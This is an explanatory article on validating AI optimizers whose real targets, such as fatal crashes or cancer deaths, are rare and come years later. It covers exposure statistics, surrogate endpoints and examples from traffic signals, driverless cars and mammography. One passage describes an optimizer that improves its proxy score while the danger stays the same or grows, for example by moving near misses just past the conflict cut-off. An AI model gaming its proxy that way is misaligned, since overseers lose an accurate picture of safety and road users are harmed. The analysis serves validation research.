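# Validating AI optimizers whose true objective is rare events observed only years later

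## Why rare and delayed outcomes are hard to validate against

Validating an AI system means gathering evidence that it does what its developers want. For many systems that evidence arrives quickly. If a program sorts letters by postcode, its developers can count its errors the same day. Evidence arrives slowly for systems meant to prevent fatal crashes, equipment failures or deaths from disease, because these events are rare and some happen only years after the system has acted. Developers therefore train and judge these systems on quantities they can measure sooner, often in a simulator. A validator then has to find out how far success on those quantities means success at preventing the events.

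An optimizer here is a system that chooses actions or settings to raise a score. It may do so by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward), by search, or because its developers keep tuning it against the score. The true outcome is the event that the optimizer should reduce, such as a fatal crash or a death. A proxy is a quantity that people use in place of the true outcome and can measure sooner or more often. Medical researchers call a proxy a surrogate endpoint when it stands in for an outcome that patients care about, as tumour size does for survival. Exposure is the amount of activity in which the event could occur, such as miles driven or patient-years. The benchmark rate is how often the event occurs without the optimizer, and the optimizer's own rate means little without this comparison.

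### A city that retimes its traffic signals

A city might use software to set the timing of 200 traffic signals. In an ordinary year, those junctions have 2 fatal crashes and another 400 that injure someone. The true outcome the city wants is fewer crashes of both kinds. There are too few crashes to train on, so the developers reward the software for reducing near misses and delay.

Traffic engineers use a stricter term for a near miss, "traffic conflict", which means an encounter in which road users would collide if neither changed course or speed. They identify conflicts with measures such as time to collision (TTC) and post-encroachment time (PET). TTC is the number of seconds until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and path. PET is the number of seconds between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. An encounter counts as a conflict if the time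 is below a chosen cut-off. Engineers have often set the TTC cut-off at 1.5 seconds on judgement alone, and Al-Haideri, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Latent Class Logit Kernel Framework for Surrogate Safety* that the choice strongly affects how dangerous a site appears.

The example is invented, but cities and researchers already do most of what it describes. Google's Project Green Light recommends signal timings based on driving trends in Google Maps, and city engineers apply them. Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025) reports that the project had reached 114 Boston intersections by May 2025. The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* quotes the chief of streets as saying that it "helps keep Boston moving safely". The announcement lists an average of 13.5% less delay, 20% fewer unnecessary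 stops and some fuel savings, but gives no figure for crashes. Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* reported that about 20 cities were taking part by July 2026. Researchers who do include safety in the reward tend to report conflicts rather than crashes. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025), the conflict rate at simulated intersections was 2.85% when the software controlled 90% of the vehicles, against 20.58% for an earlier method. Better safety evidence is needed because intersections account for roughly a quarter of American traffic deaths, according to the US Federal Highway Administration's *About Intersection Safety*.

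Driverless cars have accumulated far more exposure. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Its rate of crashes with a serious injury or worse was 0.01 per million miles, against a benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas, or about 3 crashes where the benchmark predicts about 58. This is strong evidence about serious injuries, but the category also includes deaths, and Waymo charts no separate rate for them. Waymo also doesn't wait for such counts before releasing new software. It relies on a safety case, a structured argument backed by test results. One of the tests uses a proxy, comparing the software's collision avoidance with that of a model driver who is sober and watching the road.

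In medicine, the wait for outcomes is longer. The Swedish MASAI trial tested an AI system that decides whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helps them find suspicious areas. Breast screening aims to reduce deaths from breast cancer, but the trial's main measure was interval cancers, which screening misses and which are found before the next round or within two years of the last. The researchers randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In January 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This result is enough to conclude that the AI arm was not much worse, but not that it was better, and any effect on deaths would take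 even longer to observe.

### Too few events, and too late

In the signal example, if fatal crashes happen independently at an average of 2 a year, the city has about a one in seven chance of a year with none, even if the software does nothing. The city could then wrongly credit the software with ending road deaths at those junctions. If the software instead doubled the average to 4 a year, the city would still record 2 or fewer in roughly one year out of four, and in those years nobody would notice the harm. Serious crashes were similarly scarce when Waymo arrived in Atlanta. Waymo calculated that a typical human driver would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the first 5.4 million miles there, so having no such crashes over that distance would not have distinguished the software from a person.

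The 400 injury crashes provide a much larger sample. But most of them are not nearly fatal, and a timing plan could reduce the mild ones without reducing the fatal ones. The injury count is therefore still a proxy for deaths, though a closer one than near misses. Crash records also have faults, which Al-Haideri and colleagues list as underreporting, inconsistent grading of severity and late availability.

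Outcomes can take years to observe because they are rare or because they come long after their cause, and a larger sample shortens only the first kind of delay. Bad signal timing causes crashes the same day, but enough crashes to judge the timing take years to accumulate, so a city with 2,000 junctions would learn faster than one with 200. The deaths that cancer screening prevents would have come years after the test, however many people are recruited. *All‐cause mortality versus cancer‐specific mortality as outcome in cancer screening trials* models a single examination of the lower bowel. In that model, a trial with 8,000 people in each arm needs 18 years to show a significant difference in deaths from colorectal cancer, while larger trials can show one after 4 years. Showing a difference in deaths from all causes takes at least 600,000 people in each arm, followed for 12 years.

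The system being tested also changes while researchers wait for outcomes. Sasieni, Swanton and Neal (2025), in *The National Health Service–Galleri multicancer screening trial*, point to several trials of ovarian, bowel and lung screening that each took at least 15 years to publish their effect on deaths. Screening and treatment both change over such a period, so the result may apply to a test that nobody would still choose. AI software changes faster. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of its AI system, Transpara, and version 2.1 was available to clinics from December 2024, more than a year before the trial's main result appeared.

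*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. Among 200 interval cancers, the share with the highest score barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%, but 23 cancers entered the top group and 24 left it. In MASAI, two radiologists read each examination with the top score, so the newer version would send a different set of women to a second reader. It may well do better overall, but MASAI did not test it.

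Traffic systems also change while their outcomes are being measured. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent comparison published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in July 2026, found 68% fewer crashes per mile than for human drivers. It used crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and covered about 50 million driverless miles, less than a fifth of what the fleet had driven by the time of publication. By then, Waymo had also added airports and merged its service areas around San Francisco. In the signal example, the changes come from software updates and everything else the city does to its roads. Boston's traffic centre typically makes over 1,000 signal adjustments a month.

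### Three questions about a proxy

Because the true outcome is rare and observed only years later, validation depends mostly on a proxy. People often say that a proxy "works" without specifying which of three things they mean.

Past records can show whether the proxy is correlated with the outcome. For instance, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) found in *From Lagging to Leading* that road segments with more hard braking also had more crashes. In the imagined city, near misses and injuries are clearly correlated, because busy junctions have more of both than quiet ones. This helps the city decide which junctions deserve attention, but it doesn't show what happens when somebody changes the signals.

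An optimizer can improve a proxy while making the true outcome worse. Suppose the 200 junctions produce 10,000 conflicts a month, of which 9,000 are rear-end conflicts in slow queues and 1,000 are between vehicles on crossing paths. A crossing conflict is 20 times as likely to end in an injury. The software lengthens green phases and links them into waves. Queues shrink, so rear-end conflicts fall to 6,000, but vehicles arrive faster and crossing conflicts rise to 1,300. Total conflicts fall by 27%, to 7,300, yet expected injuries rise by about 10% if the injury risk per conflict of each type stays the same.

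If a rear-end conflict counts as one unit of injury risk and a crossing conflict as 20, the risk rises from 29,000 units to 32,000, and the expected number of injury crashes rises from 400 a year to about 441. Statisticians call this a surrogate paradox, where an intervention improves a proxy associated with better outcomes but makes the outcomes themselves worse.

The numbers are made up, but the effects they illustrate are common. Al-Haideri and colleagues note that slow following and low-speed manoeuvres can be counted as conflicts even though they have little to do with how crashes start. Dakota County, Minnesota, says that installing signals can reduce right-angle crashes but often increases rear-end crashes, so changing how a junction works can shift harm from one type of crash to another.

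*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) states the condition that the paradox violates. The condition, called surrogacy, is an assumption taken from the statistician Ross Prentice. It requires that, once you know the proxy and the background facts known beforehand, learning whether the intervention took place does not help you predict the true outcome. The signal software fails this condition. Under the old timings, a month with 7,300 conflicts would have had the old mixture of types and implied about 292 injury crashes a year. Under the new timings, the same number of conflicts implies 441.

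Validators often cannot check surrogacy when it matters most. They typically have past records that link the proxy to the outcome, and a recent trial that links the intervention to the proxy, but no data with all three. Athey and colleagues point out that surrogacy then has no testable implications. Validators have to argue for it or rely on evidence from earlier interventions whose outcomes are already known.

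The NHS-Galleri trial in England faced this difficulty. More than 142,000 volunteers gave yearly blood samples, and the researchers screened a randomly chosen group's samples for many cancers at once while storing the control group's. They chose diagnoses at stages 3 and 4 as the main measure because waiting for data on deaths would take too long. They acknowledged that late-stage diagnoses could fall without any lives being saved, for example if the cancers found early were too aggressive for early treatment to work. In 2026 the researchers reported no reduction in stage 3 and 4 diagnoses combined. Stage 4 diagnoses alone fell by at least 20% in the second and third rounds of screening, but there were more stage 3 diagnoses among people who had the test. Two reasonable proxies therefore gave different results, and the analysis of deaths is still a few years away.

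A proxy that has tracked the true outcome in the past may stop tracking it once an optimizer selects for it. Suppose the city's engineers had once lengthened the pause in which every approach shows red, and both conflicts and injuries had fallen. The proxy would have been a good guide to that change. The software tries thousands of timing plans and keeps those with the lowest score for conflicts and delay. If the cameras track only vehicles, the score doesn't penalize a plan that makes pedestrians wait so long that they cross against the signal. If the cut-off for a conflict is 1.5 seconds, a plan that turns many 1.4-second encounters into 1.6-second ones looks like a large gain but barely changes the danger. No engineer would have proposed these plans, so past experience gives no warning about them. A search through thousands of plans will tend to find them, because it favours any plan whose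 score understates the danger. With enough optimization, the proxy can keep improving while the true outcome stops improving and begins to worsen, which is called overoptimization.

Signal control offers some direct evidence that training on a mismatched score loses some benefit, but not that it causes harm. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trained signal controllers on their usual reward, then scored them on a hidden objective that in some settings included emissions or time-to-collision (TTC) conflicts. On every road network and in every setting, these controllers did worse than one trained directly on the hidden objective. Two of three methods for closing the gap typically left the controller worse off than no correction. Even so, a controller that trails the best available could still improve on what the city had before. The benchmark also models only vehicles,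 and its safety term counts conflicts rather than crashes, so it measures the gap between two proxies. According to *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026), the driver models in such simulators were originally designed to reproduce traffic flow and have limited realism for conflicts.

A validator therefore starts by calculating how much exposure it would take to validate the optimizer on the true outcome alone. If that much exposure can't be collected, the validator checks the proxy against past outcomes, then against past interventions, then while an optimizer is optimizing it, and uses simulation to estimate failures too rare to have been observed. The last steps are to specify how the city, company or hospital will count true outcomes after release, and to decide, before those counts are available, whether to release the optimizer.

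## Calculating how much exposure the true outcome requires

The exposure a validator needs depends on the benchmark rate, the size of the improvement and the risk of error the validator will accept. The usual starting point is a Poisson model, which assumes that events happen independently and at a constant average rate. If the rate is λ per unit of exposure, the expected number of events in n units is λn, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−λn).

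### A record with no events

Suppose n units of exposure pass without an event. The 95% upper bound on the event rate λ is the value at which the chance of seeing no events would be only 5%. Setting e^(−λn) to 0.05 gives λn = 2.996, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. In the signal example, 18 months without a fatal crash rule out only average rates above 2 a year, which was the city's old rate.

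*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) makes this calculation for driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 2.996 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. For reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common, the distance falls to 3.9 million miles and the time to two months.

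A fleet that drove the 275 million miles without a death would have shown only that it was no worse than human drivers. Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of covering that distance without a death, and one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

### The size of the improvement

To show that an optimizer improves on the benchmark, a validator compares the number of events with the number the benchmark predicts. A one-sided 5% test has at most a 5% chance of finding an improvement when there is none. The test's power is its chance of detecting a real improvement of a given size, and researchers often aim for 80%.

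If the benchmark predicts m events, the count typically varies by about √m through chance alone. An optimizer that removes a share A of the events lowers the expected count by Am. This drop has to exceed 1.645√m to guard against a false finding, plus 0.842√((1−A)m) to give 80% power. Solving for m gives

m = [(1.645 + 0.842√(1−A)) / A]²

Detecting a 20% reduction therefore requires about 144 expected events, and detecting a 50% reduction requires about 20. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the required exposure because the formula divides by the square of A.

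| True reduction | Events expected at the benchmark rate | Wait for fatal crashes in the city | Wait for injury crashes in the city | Miles at the 2013 US death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 2,400 | 1,200 years | 6 years | 223 billion |
| 20% | 144 | 72 years | 4 months | 13 billion |
| 50% | 20 | 10 years | 18 days | 1.8 billion |
| 90% (74% power) | 3 | 18 months | 3 days | 275 million |

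The formula is unreliable for very small counts, so the last row uses exact Poisson probabilities. With 3 expected events, only a count of zero is unusual enough to pass the test. If an optimizer removes 90% of events, the expected count falls to 0.3, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.3), or 74%. With 4.7 expected events, an optimizer can pass with up to one event, and the power rises to 92%.

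The four months for injury crashes are also a minimum. Crashes vary with the seasons, so the city would have to compare the same months of different years. It would also have to estimate the old rate from its own records. If the periods before and after the change were equally long, each would need about 278 expected injury crashes, or roughly eight months of data. This extra time isn't needed when the benchmark is based on much more data than the optimizer has. In one of its comparisons, Waymo found that the confidence interval barely changed once the human benchmark covered more than 100 million miles.

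Harm would also take years to detect. If the software doubled fatal crashes, the city would need about four and a half years of data for a one-sided 5% test to have close to 80% power. By then the software would have caused about nine extra fatal crashes.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a 20% reduction in deaths would take 5 billion miles with 50% power, or 11 billion with 80%. A 5% reduction would take 215 billion miles, nearly 10,000 years for their fleet of 100 cars. Their distances are slightly shorter than those in the table because their formula uses only the chance variation at the improved rate. At the human rate, about 124 deaths would be expected over their 11.3 billion miles instead of 144, so the power is a little over 70% rather than 80%. This difference hardly matters to a developer who has driven a few million miles.

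A more serious problem is that the benchmark death rate would change during such a long test. The American rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, a drop of 37% in 19 years. Over the 72 years that the city would need, changes in vehicles and medical care could easily shift the rate by more than the 20% effect it was trying to measure.

### Adding the delay

For an outcome that comes long after its cause, the expected number of events that a validator has seen by time t is

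exposure × rate × share of events that have surfaced by t

A hypothetical hospital network uses an AI system to decide how closely to monitor 200,000 patients, all starting on the same day. Without the system, 1 patient in 1,000 would die of the disease within ten years, with no deaths in the first two years and an even spread over the next eight. At this benchmark rate, the network would expect 200 deaths. To have an 80% chance of showing a 20% reduction, it needs to follow the patients until 144 of those deaths, or 72%, would have been expected, which takes about 7.8 years.

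With 400,000 patients the wait falls to 4.9 years, and with a million to about 3.2, but it can never fall below two years. Recruitment also takes time. If the network enrols its 200,000 patients in five yearly groups of 40,000, the average patient starts two years later and the wait is about 9.8 years.

Ignoring the delay can make a useless system look effective. After four years, the expected number of deaths in the network would be 50 even if the system did nothing, because only a quarter of the eventual 200 would have appeared by then. Comparing the 50 with the 200 would give a false 75% reduction, so the benchmark has to cover the same length of follow-up. Records can also lag behind events. For example, when Waymo has not obtained the police report on a crash, it lists the crash's serious-injury status as "unknown".

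The formula also assumes that the optimizer doesn't change when deaths happen. If the system postponed every death by a year, the network would count 50 deaths after five years instead of 75. That would look like a one-third reduction in mortality, although everyone who would have died of the disease would still die of it. The network can also miss a real benefit if it comes late, as it does in cancer screening. If the system prevented 20% of the deaths that would come after year five and none of the earlier ones, total deaths after ten years would be only 12.5% lower, and the network would have little better than an even chance of detecting the difference.

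### What engineers concluded about life-critical software

Engineers faced the same problem with aircraft software, whose required failure rates are far lower than those of human drivers. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or over 1.1 million years. A tester running 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years, on average, for the first failure, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

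Butler and Finelli showed that the common practice of fixing each bug as it is found and extrapolating the improvement doesn't shorten the wait enough. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

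Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more fail together only about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more joint failures than independence predicts. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes about as much testing as a single program would need.

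Despite these results, it may still be possible to test some optimizers on their true outcome. Assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour, human driving causes about one death per 3.7 million hours, and matching that rate is a few thousand times less demanding than meeting the aircraft requirement. Butler and Finelli also assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of a system, whereas a commercial fleet has many more. By June 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had driven nearly the distance that Kalra and Paddock thought impractical for a test fleet.

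Even a long record without failures is weak evidence about the future. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes an observer who initially considers all failure rates equally plausible. After a system has run for a time T without failing, this observer should put the chance of it surviving a further time t at T/(T + t). If the city has had no fatal crash for 18 months, the observer would give even odds of another 18 months without one and only a 13% chance of another ten years.

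An observer can reach a more confident forecast only by starting with more confidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered a system that was required to have an even chance of running for a million hours and had run for 1,000 hours in testing without failure. In one of their examples, an observer who accepted the system after the test must already have given it a 46% chance of lasting a million hours, so the test added only four percentage points.

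### Starting with some confidence

Developers usually have evidence before they begin testing in the real world. Bayesian inference can include it as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible event rates that the analyst updates with the test results. But a complete prior includes many details that nobody can justify, and when a test produces few or no events, those details can determine the answer.

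Conservative Bayesian inference does not require the assessor to specify a full prior distribution. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) develops a version for driverless cars in which the assessor supplies three numbers: the developers' target failure rate, ε; the assessor's confidence before road testing that the car has met that target, θ; and a floor, a failure rate so low that no car could beat it, for instance because tyres sometimes burst. Many priors fit these numbers. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the developers' claim, so the assessor's real confidence should be at least that high.

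If the developer claims that the failure rate is no higher than p, and the test produces no failures, the worst prior places probability θ on the target rate, ε, and the remaining 1−θ on a rate just above p, where an unacceptable car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. The odds that the claim is true start at θ to 1−θ, and driving n miles without a failure multiplies them by about e^((p−ε)n).

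Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles without a death would give 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. They set the target at 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who starts 90% confident that the car meets this target needs 69 million miles, and one who starts 10% confident needs 476 million, compared with 275 million in the RAND calculation. By Zhao's formula, the method requires fewer miles than RAND's only if the initial confidence is above about 50%, and an assessor who starts at 95% needs no road testing.

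The saving therefore comes from a strong prior. The assessor who needs 69 million miles is 90% sure, before any road testing, that the car is 100 times as safe as a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this confidence on simulation, the record of similar systems, and simple backup mechanisms that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. The case for such confidence is much weaker when an optimizer's safety depends entirely on a learned model.

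With the same 90% prior, a single death during testing would raise the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The worst prior would then assume that a good car has the floor death rate, which makes a death during testing almost impossible, so one death is strong evidence that the car is not good.

A conservative analysis is guaranteed to be cautious only about the quantity that the analyst minimised. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for one measure, such as confidence in a bound, can give overly optimistic results when reused for another, such as the expected failure rate. Poor records can also make an assessment too optimistic. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a monitor that decides when a car should intervene. If the monitor's log counts failures without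 separating false alarms from missed hazards, even an analysis intended to be conservative can make the monitor look safer than the evidence justifies.

### When an update changes the system

All these calculations assume that the system doesn't change during the test. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires testing to use the software version that the reliability claim covers. If this rule is applied strictly, each update resets the count to zero, and a developer who updates every few weeks can never finish the test.

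Zhao and colleagues reply that old miles still count to the extent that the assessor believes the new version is no worse. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the update did no harm, the new version needs no further miles. With 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million, or ten months for RAND's fleet of 100 cars. With 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed from scratch. It needs more because the assessor had 90% confidence that the old version met its target, but knows only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one.

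The reply requires evidence that an update is harmless. A history of improvement isn't enough, because one bad update can break the trend and nobody will notice until the next failure. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about bug fixes, which can introduce new faults of any severity. Zhao and colleagues suggest getting this evidence from simulator tests before release and from libraries of situations that earlier versions handled correctly.

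*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) suggests that old evidence can replace only some of the new evidence needed. It considers a car that moves from winter to summer driving with its software unchanged, and assumes 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In its example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replaced only about 120 summer ones, and each further winter scenario added less. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

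Insurers can't wait for each version to build up its own record either. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) proposes estimating crash rates jointly across software versions and cities, so that the estimate for a version with few miles also uses data from the others. This is reasonable for setting a premium, where errors in both directions can average out. It is less suitable for approving a release, because pooling pulls the estimate for an unusually dangerous version towards those of the safer ones until that version has had enough crashes of its own.

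Updates also give an optimizer more chances to pass by luck. If the city put 20 useless timing plans through separate 5% tests, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on self-improving robots, calls for statistical error control whenever developers select repeatedly among versions. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among the 20 plans, testing each at 0.25%. Detecting a 20% reduction with 80% power would then require about 317 expected events per plan instead of 144. Reaching 317 would take nine and a half months for injury crashes and 158 years for fatal ones.

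## Checking a proxy against past outcomes

The cheapest way to test a proxy is to check it against existing records. In road safety, for example, a validator can check whether the places with more near misses also had more crashes. Researchers have done this since they began counting near misses in the late 1960s, and they have often found a correlation. They have had more difficulty showing that near misses provide more information about crashes than a plain traffic count does, or that a relationship found in one place holds in another.

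### How to measure a near miss

For one vehicle following another in a straight line,

TTC = gap / closing speed

A car that is 20 metres behind a slower one and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision (TTC) of 2 seconds. TTC is defined only while the two are on course to collide, and it changes from moment to moment, so researchers usually record its lowest value in each encounter. *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions* (Davis, Hourdos and Xiong) describes a Swedish method that instead uses the TTC at the moment a road user starts to brake or swerve. For vehicles on crossing paths, calculating TTC requires predicting where each vehicle's whole outline will be and finding when the outlines first overlap. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) cites evidence that the straight-line formula can differ from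 this fuller calculation by roughly 20%, even when TTC is below 1.5 seconds.

PET needs no prediction of speed or path:

PET = time the second road user arrives − time the first one leaves

Post-encroachment time (PET) suits crossing traffic and pedestrians. But it can be measured only after the second road user has arrived, so a controller cannot use it to prevent a collision in that encounter.

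A short time-to-collision (TTC) or post-encroachment time (PET) doesn't always mean danger. Johnsson (2020), in *Surrogate Measures of Safety with a Focus on Vulnerable Road Users*, reviewed video of encounters in which either measure was below 1.5 seconds. Some looked dangerous, but in many more the road users were in full control. Neither measure accounts for how severe the injuries from a collision would have been.

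The deceleration needed to avoid a crash takes more account of speed. If the driver behind brakes at once and the vehicle ahead keeps its speed, then

required deceleration = closing speed² / (2 × gap) = closing speed / (2 × TTC)

At a time to collision (TTC) of 1.5 seconds, a driver closing at 5 metres per second needs to brake at 1.7 m/s², which is gentle, while a driver closing at 20 metres per second needs to brake at 6.7 m/s², near the limit for an ordinary car. Both count equally in a tally of encounters with a TTC of 1.5 seconds or less. Required deceleration is therefore a more sensible measure in theory, but Johnsson's review of research up to 2015 found no study that had validated a deceleration-based measure against crashes.

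Hard braking is the easiest of the four to collect. It means a vehicle's actual deceleration passed a threshold, which a phone or the car itself can detect without observing any other road user. The data therefore don't include the reason for braking, and a driver who crashes without braking leaves no hard-braking event. Studies also use different thresholds, so their counts aren't comparable. Google's researchers used 3 m/s² (Arora and Li, 2026, *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk*), while *Evaluating harsh braking events as a surrogate measure*, a study of New Jersey interstates, used about 1.8 m/s².

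### The pyramid from encounters to deaths

Researchers often picture traffic as a pyramid. Ordinary encounters form the base, with conflicts above them, then minor crashes, injury crashes and, at the tip, fatal crashes. Davis and colleagues trace the idea to Heinrich, who studied industrial accidents and conjectured that the ratios between levels were stable. If that were true of traffic, a city that cut conflicts by a quarter could expect a quarter fewer deaths.

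*The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006) collected data that can be used to check the ratios. The researchers fitted 100 cars around Washington, DC, with cameras and sensors and recorded about 2 million miles of driving. They defined a near-crash as an event that required a rapid evasive manoeuvre, close to the vehicle's limits, and a crash as any measurable contact, however light.

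| Type of conflict | Crashes | Near-crashes | Near-crashes per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object or obstacle in the road | 9 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Single vehicle | 24 | 48 | 2 |
| Vehicle behind | 12 | 70 | 6 |
| Vehicle ahead | 15 | 380 | 25 |
| Vehicle in the next lane | 1 | 115 | 115 |
| Vehicle crossing at an intersection | 0 | 27 | – |
| All types, including others | 69 | 761 | 11 |

The overall ratio of 11 to 1 averages very different ratios, so it would change if the mix of conflicts changed. Part of the spread comes from the broad definition of a crash, because three-quarters of the single-vehicle crashes were light contacts or tyre strikes. Dingus and colleagues found the ratios more consistent for the 12 of the 69 crashes that were reported to police, but the ratios still ranged from 6 to 95 near-crashes per crash among conflict types with at least one reported crash.

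The ratio of near-crashes to crashes also differed within a single type. Drivers had 148 near-crashes and no crashes when the vehicle ahead was slowing down, but 115 near-crashes and 13 crashes when it had already stopped. At the ratio for stopped vehicles, 148 near-crashes would have come with about 17 crashes. A system that prevented only near-crashes behind slowing vehicles could therefore have removed more than half of the near-crashes with a vehicle ahead without preventing any of the crashes in this sample.

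One explanation is that crashes and last-moment hard braking often involve different drivers. Inattention contributed to 14 of the 15 crashes with a vehicle ahead, but to only about a third of the milder incidents. Johnsson describes two theories of how conflicts relate to crashes. In one, every crash begins as a conflict in which evasive action fails. In the other, conflicts and crashes are separate results of evasive action, and crashes may involve factors that conflicts lack. If the second theory is right, counting conflicts could miss what causes crashes.

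The pyramid's shape also varies. Johnsson cites work by Åse Svensson that found a shape closer to a diamond, with moderately severe encounters more common than the mildest ones. The shape depended on the junction's design and on what the road users were doing. According to Davis and colleagues, some studies from the 1980s found more crashes where there were more conflicts, but two of the more comprehensive studies also found cases with no relationship or a negative one. Konrad, Dabiri and colleagues (2025) cite a later review that found no definitive validation of the link between conflicts and crashes, even in ordinary traffic. A validator therefore needs to test the chosen proxy on the type of crash and the kind of road where the optimizer will work before using it to estimate a crash rate.

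### Hard braking in California and Virginia

Google's hard-braking study is one of the largest of these tests. Li and colleagues matched braking events from Android Auto, Google's in-car phone software, to police-reported crashes of any severity on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,500 in Virginia. The crash data covered ten years and included about 1.3 million crashes in California and 428,000 in Virginia. The braking data covered one month, September 2025.

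The proxy's main attraction is its wider coverage of the network: segments with hard-braking events outnumbered segments with reported crashes by 18 to 1. However, segments with no braking events had slightly higher crash rates than those with the lowest positive braking rates. Li and colleagues explain that many of the segments with no events had too little traffic to produce one in the time available, so a zero did not mean that the road was safe.

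To separate the effect of traffic from that of risk, the researchers used a model of the form

expected crashes = vehicle-miles × exp(β₀ + β₁ log(braking rate) + other road features)

The vehicle-miles term accounts for exposure, because a long or busy segment has more crashes at the same level of risk. The braking rate is the number of events per mile driven. The other features include the type of road, the number of lanes and the presence of a ramp. Li and colleagues used a negative binomial model because the variance of the crash counts was greater than their mean. A Poisson model requires the two to be equal, while a negative binomial model has an extra parameter for the additional variation.

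The braking coefficient, β₁, was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. Both were statistically significant, but the relationship was much stronger in Virginia. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the braking rate multiplies expected crashes by 2 to the power β₁, which means 17% more crashes in Virginia and about 1% more in California. For a segment with ten times the braking rate, the model predicts 70% more crashes in Virginia and 5% more in California. If the logarithm is base 10, doubling the rate would go with about 7% more crashes in Virginia and 0.6% more in California, which is still a large difference.

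Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the two coefficients are about ten standard errors apart. Li and colleagues suggest differences in traffic, infrastructure and driving behaviour, but don't determine which of these matters. A third state could not know in advance whether its figure would be closer to 17% or 1%, or outside that range. It could reasonably expect more crashes on segments with more hard braking, and use the braking rate to choose which roads to inspect. To predict how many more crashes, it would have to fit the model to its own crash records.

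The researchers' case study also supports using the proxy for screening more than for prediction. On a short stretch of California freeway where Highways 101 and 880 meet, the braking rate was over 70 times the average for the state's freeways, and there was a crash about every six weeks for a decade. Arora and Li take this as validation that hard braking can identify dangerous places without a long crash history. Yet the California coefficient implies that a braking rate 70 times as high goes with only about 9% more crashes, while the coefficient for ramps implies about three and a half times as many. Most of the increase the model predicts for this site therefore comes from the ramps, which an engineer could find on a map. Because the researchers chose the site for its high crash rate, a stronger test would take the segments with the most braking and check how many had high crash rates.

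The simple correlation in California can still be strong. Ramps and difficult merges cause both braking and crashes, and β₁ measures only what braking adds after the model accounts for the other features. Before that adjustment, crash rates rose with braking rates on each type of road in both states.

The study compares places, so it doesn't show what will happen when the city in the signal example changes its signals. Nothing in the data supports reading the coefficients as the effect of changing the braking rate. If they did describe that effect, halving the rate would reduce 400 crashes a year to about 341 in a city like those in Virginia and about 394 in one like those in California. But a badly designed merge causes both braking and crashes, so software that persuaded drivers to brake more gently could lower the braking rate and leave the merge as dangerous as before. Nearly all the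 crashes also happened before the month of braking data, so the relationship depends on features that stay the same for years, such as the layout of the road. It cannot establish that a change in braking this month predicts a change in crashes next month.

### Near misses or just more encounters?

Busy junctions have more near misses and more crashes, so a near-miss proxy could correlate well with crashes even if it contained no information about the risk per vehicle. To be worth using, the proxy has to predict crashes better than a traffic count does.

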